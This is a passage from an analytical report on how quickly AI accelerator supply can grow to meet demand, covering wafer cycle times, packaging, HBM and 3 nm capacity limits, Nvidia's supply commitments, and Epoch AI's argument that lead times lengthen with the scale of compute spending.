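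Demand was also uncertain. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre GPU sales out of its revenue forecasts, so it had reason to be cautious about starting wafers for chips it might not be able to sell. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on 17 November Kress, then acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Any wafers from the March restart could have been stored for months at some stage, or gone to customers elsewhere.

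AMD's experience with the MI308X, its own chip for China, has the same limitation. According to Epoch, AMD wrote down $800 million of these chips in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, when it obtained export licences and sold some of them. AMD had made those chips before the write-down, so the gap of roughly six months was the time it waited for permission to sell them.

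## How fast chip supply can respond to demand

When demand for accelerators rises, suppliers can sell finished stock within weeks. They can also start more wafers on idle lines or lines taken from other products, and deliver the chips one cycle time later. If no lines are available, they have to add some, which takes nine months to about five years.

### Stock and free lines

Selling finished stock is the fastest way to meet a rise in demand, but it adds little supply. Nvidia's finished products seem to wait four or five weeks before it records the sale, so selling all of its stock would provide a one-time supply of about a month's output. Some of that stock may also be reserved for particular customers, as the H200s that Nvidia held for China were.

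Starting more wafers can raise output permanently, but only after a delay. In the earlier example, a supply chain with spare production capacity and a six-month cycle time raises its starts from 100,000 accelerators a month to 150,000. If orders have just jumped by the same amount, it falls short by 50,000 a month for six months, or 300,000 in total, which is three months of the old output. With the 22 to 30 weeks estimated for planned production, the shortfall would be about two and a half to three and a half months of the old output. Holding one month of that output in stock would reduce the shortfall by 100,000 accelerators.

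From the seventh month, deliveries match new orders, but the supplier still owes customers 300,000 chips. To clear the backlog within a year, it would have to start making 200,000 chips a month for the first six months and then cut back to 150,000. This is risky because customers who expect a shortage may order more chips than they need, and the supplier has to start the wafers before it knows how many they need.

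If demand grows steadily, wafer starts have to stay ahead of sales all the time. When shipments double every year and a chip takes T months to make, today's starts must match the shipments of T months from now:

wafer starts ÷ current shipments = 2^(T/12)

| Cycle time | Wafer starts above current shipments | Surplus if growth suddenly stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 33% | 0.8 months of shipments |
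| 7 months | 50% | 1.6 months of shipments |
| 9 months | 68% | 2.8 months of shipments |

The last column shows the surplus if the company immediately cuts its starts to the current level of shipments but finishes everything already in production. This surplus is (12/ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) − T. It more than triples when the cycle lengthens from five months to nine, because a longer cycle puts more months of production in the pipeline and makes the company forecast further ahead.

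If shipments double every year, stages closer to shipment don't have to run as far above current shipments. Packaging begins about eight weeks before the chip is finished, so it has to run only 11% above. HBM that starts from blank wafers 34 weeks ahead has to run 57% above. Nvidia's revenue has recently grown at close to this rate, though the number of chips probably grew more slowly because newer products cost more.

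### Adding lines

The time it takes to add capacity varies a lot, depending on whether the new machines can go into an existing factory or need a new one. TrendForce estimated in 2023 that memory makers need 9 to 12 months to add HBM lines. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that sit under the chips. Production under the agreement should begin in the second half of 2027, and the added capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

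Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that new machines for logic fabs, largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and that it takes about two years in total to get them installed and producing good yields. It estimated that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including roughly three for construction and more for permits and other preparation. The estimates for new fabs rely heavily on American projects, so a fab in Taiwan may be quicker.

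| What suppliers add | Time from the decision or agreement |
|---|---|
| HBM lines | 9 to 12 months |
| Substrate lines (Kinsus) | 7 to 14 months to first production, 20 to 22 to the planned capacity |
| Machines in an existing logic fab | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

Packaging and test capacity seems to take about as long to expand as substrate capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, October 2026) reports that Nvidia had made deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. The extra supply should become available from 2027 through 2028.

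If a memory maker starts blank wafers only when its new HBM lines are ready, the first accelerators with that memory appear 34 weeks later, or 17 to 20 months after the decision to add the lines. The maker can probably shorten this time, because much of the work on an HBM wafer is the same as for ordinary DRAM. It could do those steps on existing machines before the new lines are ready.

### The surge of 2023

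The H100 boom is a useful test because demand rose suddenly and Nvidia published its sales every quarter. The table shows Nvidia's data-centre revenue and when the wafers would have been started if production took 22 to 30 weeks.

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Wafers started, if made to plan |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2023 | $4.3 billion | July to November 2022 |
| May to July 2023 | $10.3 billion | October 2022 to February 2023 |
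| August to October 2023 | $14.5 billion | January to May 2023 |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | $18.4 billion | April to August 2023 |

Nvidia's revenue more than doubled between the first two quarters, too soon for wafers ordered in the spring of 2023 to explain the increase. Nvidia must have started many of the chips earlier, for the H100's planned launch, or sold them from stock. The H100 also cost much more than the chip it replaced, so revenue rose faster than the number of chips sold. Extra wafer starts more likely explain the growth in the last two quarters. TSMC had spare logic capacity at the time and could reuse some idle packaging machines.

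In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage of CoWoS packaging would last about 18 months. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose by 27% from the August-to-October quarter to the next one, so supply was growing, but customers wanted more than the extra packaging lines could deliver.

Liu's 18-month forecast put the end of the shortage at about March 2025. Epoch estimates that the four largest chip designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity that quarter, so the shortage lasted at least as long as Liu expected. TSMC had added a great deal of capacity by then, but demand had grown too. The 18 months therefore shouldn't be read as the time needed to install a packaging line. The length of a shortage also depends on demand, which a supplier can forecast much less accurately than its own capacity.

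### From packaging to wafers and memory

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI collects analysts' estimates of it. These are 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Going by the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and should grow 1.4-fold in 2026. The number of accelerators TSMC can package has probably grown more slowly, because newer ones are larger, so fewer fit on each wafer.

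The slower growth in 2026 may reflect a limited supply of logic wafers rather than greater difficulty in expanding packaging. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article from March, describes packaging as tight but easing. It argues that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of logic wafers can fill. Packaging can also move to other firms. For example, Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s when it seemed that the US would allow their export to China.

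The main constraint by then was TSMC's 3 nm process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the chips in many phones and PCs. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly spending on new plant and equipment did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. As a result, it was short of cleanrooms, the filtered rooms in which chipmaking machines have to stand. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

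No 3 nm lines are free, so AI companies can get more wafers quickly only if other customers give them up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones would use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of these to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, though a wafer yields dozens of dies. The number may be low because the estimate also counts wafers for the other 3 nm chips that Rubin's racks need, such as processors and network switches.

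Wafers reassigned in mid-March would have become finished accelerators between mid-August and early October, if the memory was ready. The supply of wafers that can be reassigned is also running out. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also expect TSMC to run the lines at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs. Full lines tend to have long queues, so the time for Rubin wafers may be toward the longer end of the estimated range unless TSMC gives them priority.

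High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the next expected constraint. It was already scarce in 2023, and Epoch estimates that quarterly sales rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Memory makers can shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits, but the same wafers would meet only 20 to 27% of that demand if used for HBM. Chiam and colleagues forecast a fall of 10 to 15%, which memory makers have probably already planned for. Ordinary DRAM had also become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, which gave memory makers less reason to switch.

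### Buying ahead

A chip designer can protect itself from these delays by promising to buy parts and capacity long before it needs them. Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales:

| Date | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion (reported) |

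Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the increase in its commitments to $279 billion mainly to memory. Of that total, $92 billion falls in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029, and $12 billion later. Two-thirds of the commitments therefore fall more than six months out. If they covered only the time it takes to make chips, most would fall within the first six to nine months, so Nvidia is more likely securing production lines that suppliers still have to build or could give to other customers.

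It's less clear what the $390 billion covers. Schilling calls it supply commitments in the German news report *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, calls it "commitments" and gives a total of $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. In July, Nvidia's main table of commitments totalled $366 billion, including cloud services, data-centre leases and investments. Schilling's reading seems more likely, but if the $390 billion updates that broader total, supply commitments may have grown little since July.

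Even commitments on this scale have not closed the gap between supply and demand. On the August 2026 earnings call, NVIDIA forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) and said customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling. If supply grows by 70% while demand doubles, about 15% of demand will go unmet. The shortfall in chips could be larger, because some of the 70% will come from higher prices. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year, about 17 months away. If production lines had been free, the shortage could have been fixed much sooner, in one cycle time.

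In November Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to about 75%, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. On an unchanged base, this would be only 3% more revenue than the previous forecast implied. But the base had also grown, since revenue for the quarter to October was 7% above the middle of Nvidia's own forecast. Nvidia evidently found some extra supply within months, but not enough to meet demand. Kress, Nvidia's CFO, repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

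Early commitments can be costly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip after the 2025 export ban, equal to about a quarter of its cost of revenue that quarter. Unsold stock accounted for $1.9 billion, and most of the remaining $2.6 billion or so was probably for purchase commitments to suppliers. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge, or 4% (Nvidia, 2025).

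If Nvidia could not use 10% of the $279 billion it had committed by July, it could lose up to $28 billion, six times the H20 charge. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because Nvidia made the H20 for one market but could use most memory or wafer capacity for other products. That flexibility would help if one product failed, but much less if overall demand for accelerators fell.

### Does the delay grow with scale?

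Epoch's 2025 article argues that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to a project's lead time. A company can rent $30 million of GPUs almost at once and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. At several billion dollars it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $30 billion the chip industry has to upgrade fabs, and at $300 billion it has to build new ones, which brings the lead time to four or five years. The four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion add about four and a half years. Near its end the article implies only eight months per step, but its table fits a year better.

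Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow growth in computing hardware because investors are unsure of the returns. Investors would rather increase spending tenfold and see whether it pays off before deciding on the next increase, and each of these steps takes longer than the last. If hardware kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate at the time of the forecast, a company like OpenAI would own about $1 trillion of it around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

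Epoch's argument is about whole projects, from planning a new AI model to releasing it, and the time needed to make a chip gives it little support. An accelerator goes through the same steps whether Nvidia orders ten thousand or a million. Making ten times as many requires ten times as many units in process at once, but it takes no longer. Larger orders are more likely to exceed the capacity of existing lines, however, so the lead times for new capacity and data-centre construction provide stronger evidence for the argument. The 3 nm shortage fits it well, and Huang said in August that land, power and buildings for data centres often have to be secured two or three years ahead.

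The weaker part is the assumption that investors will wait for results before they commit to the next step. A long lead time doesn't limit growth if companies start the next projects before the first ones finish, just as a long cycle time doesn't limit a fab's output. Nvidia's commitments into fiscal 2029 suggest that at least some companies are doing this. Kress said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. This would cost about $480 billion at the $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt that Nvidia gives for Vera Rubin, or $720 billion at Huang's figure for the whole data centre. Epoch's trend without delays would reach about $770 billion in 2030. OpenAI would stay fairly close to that trend if it carried out its plans by then, but the plans depend on power, buildings and fabs that do not all exist yet.
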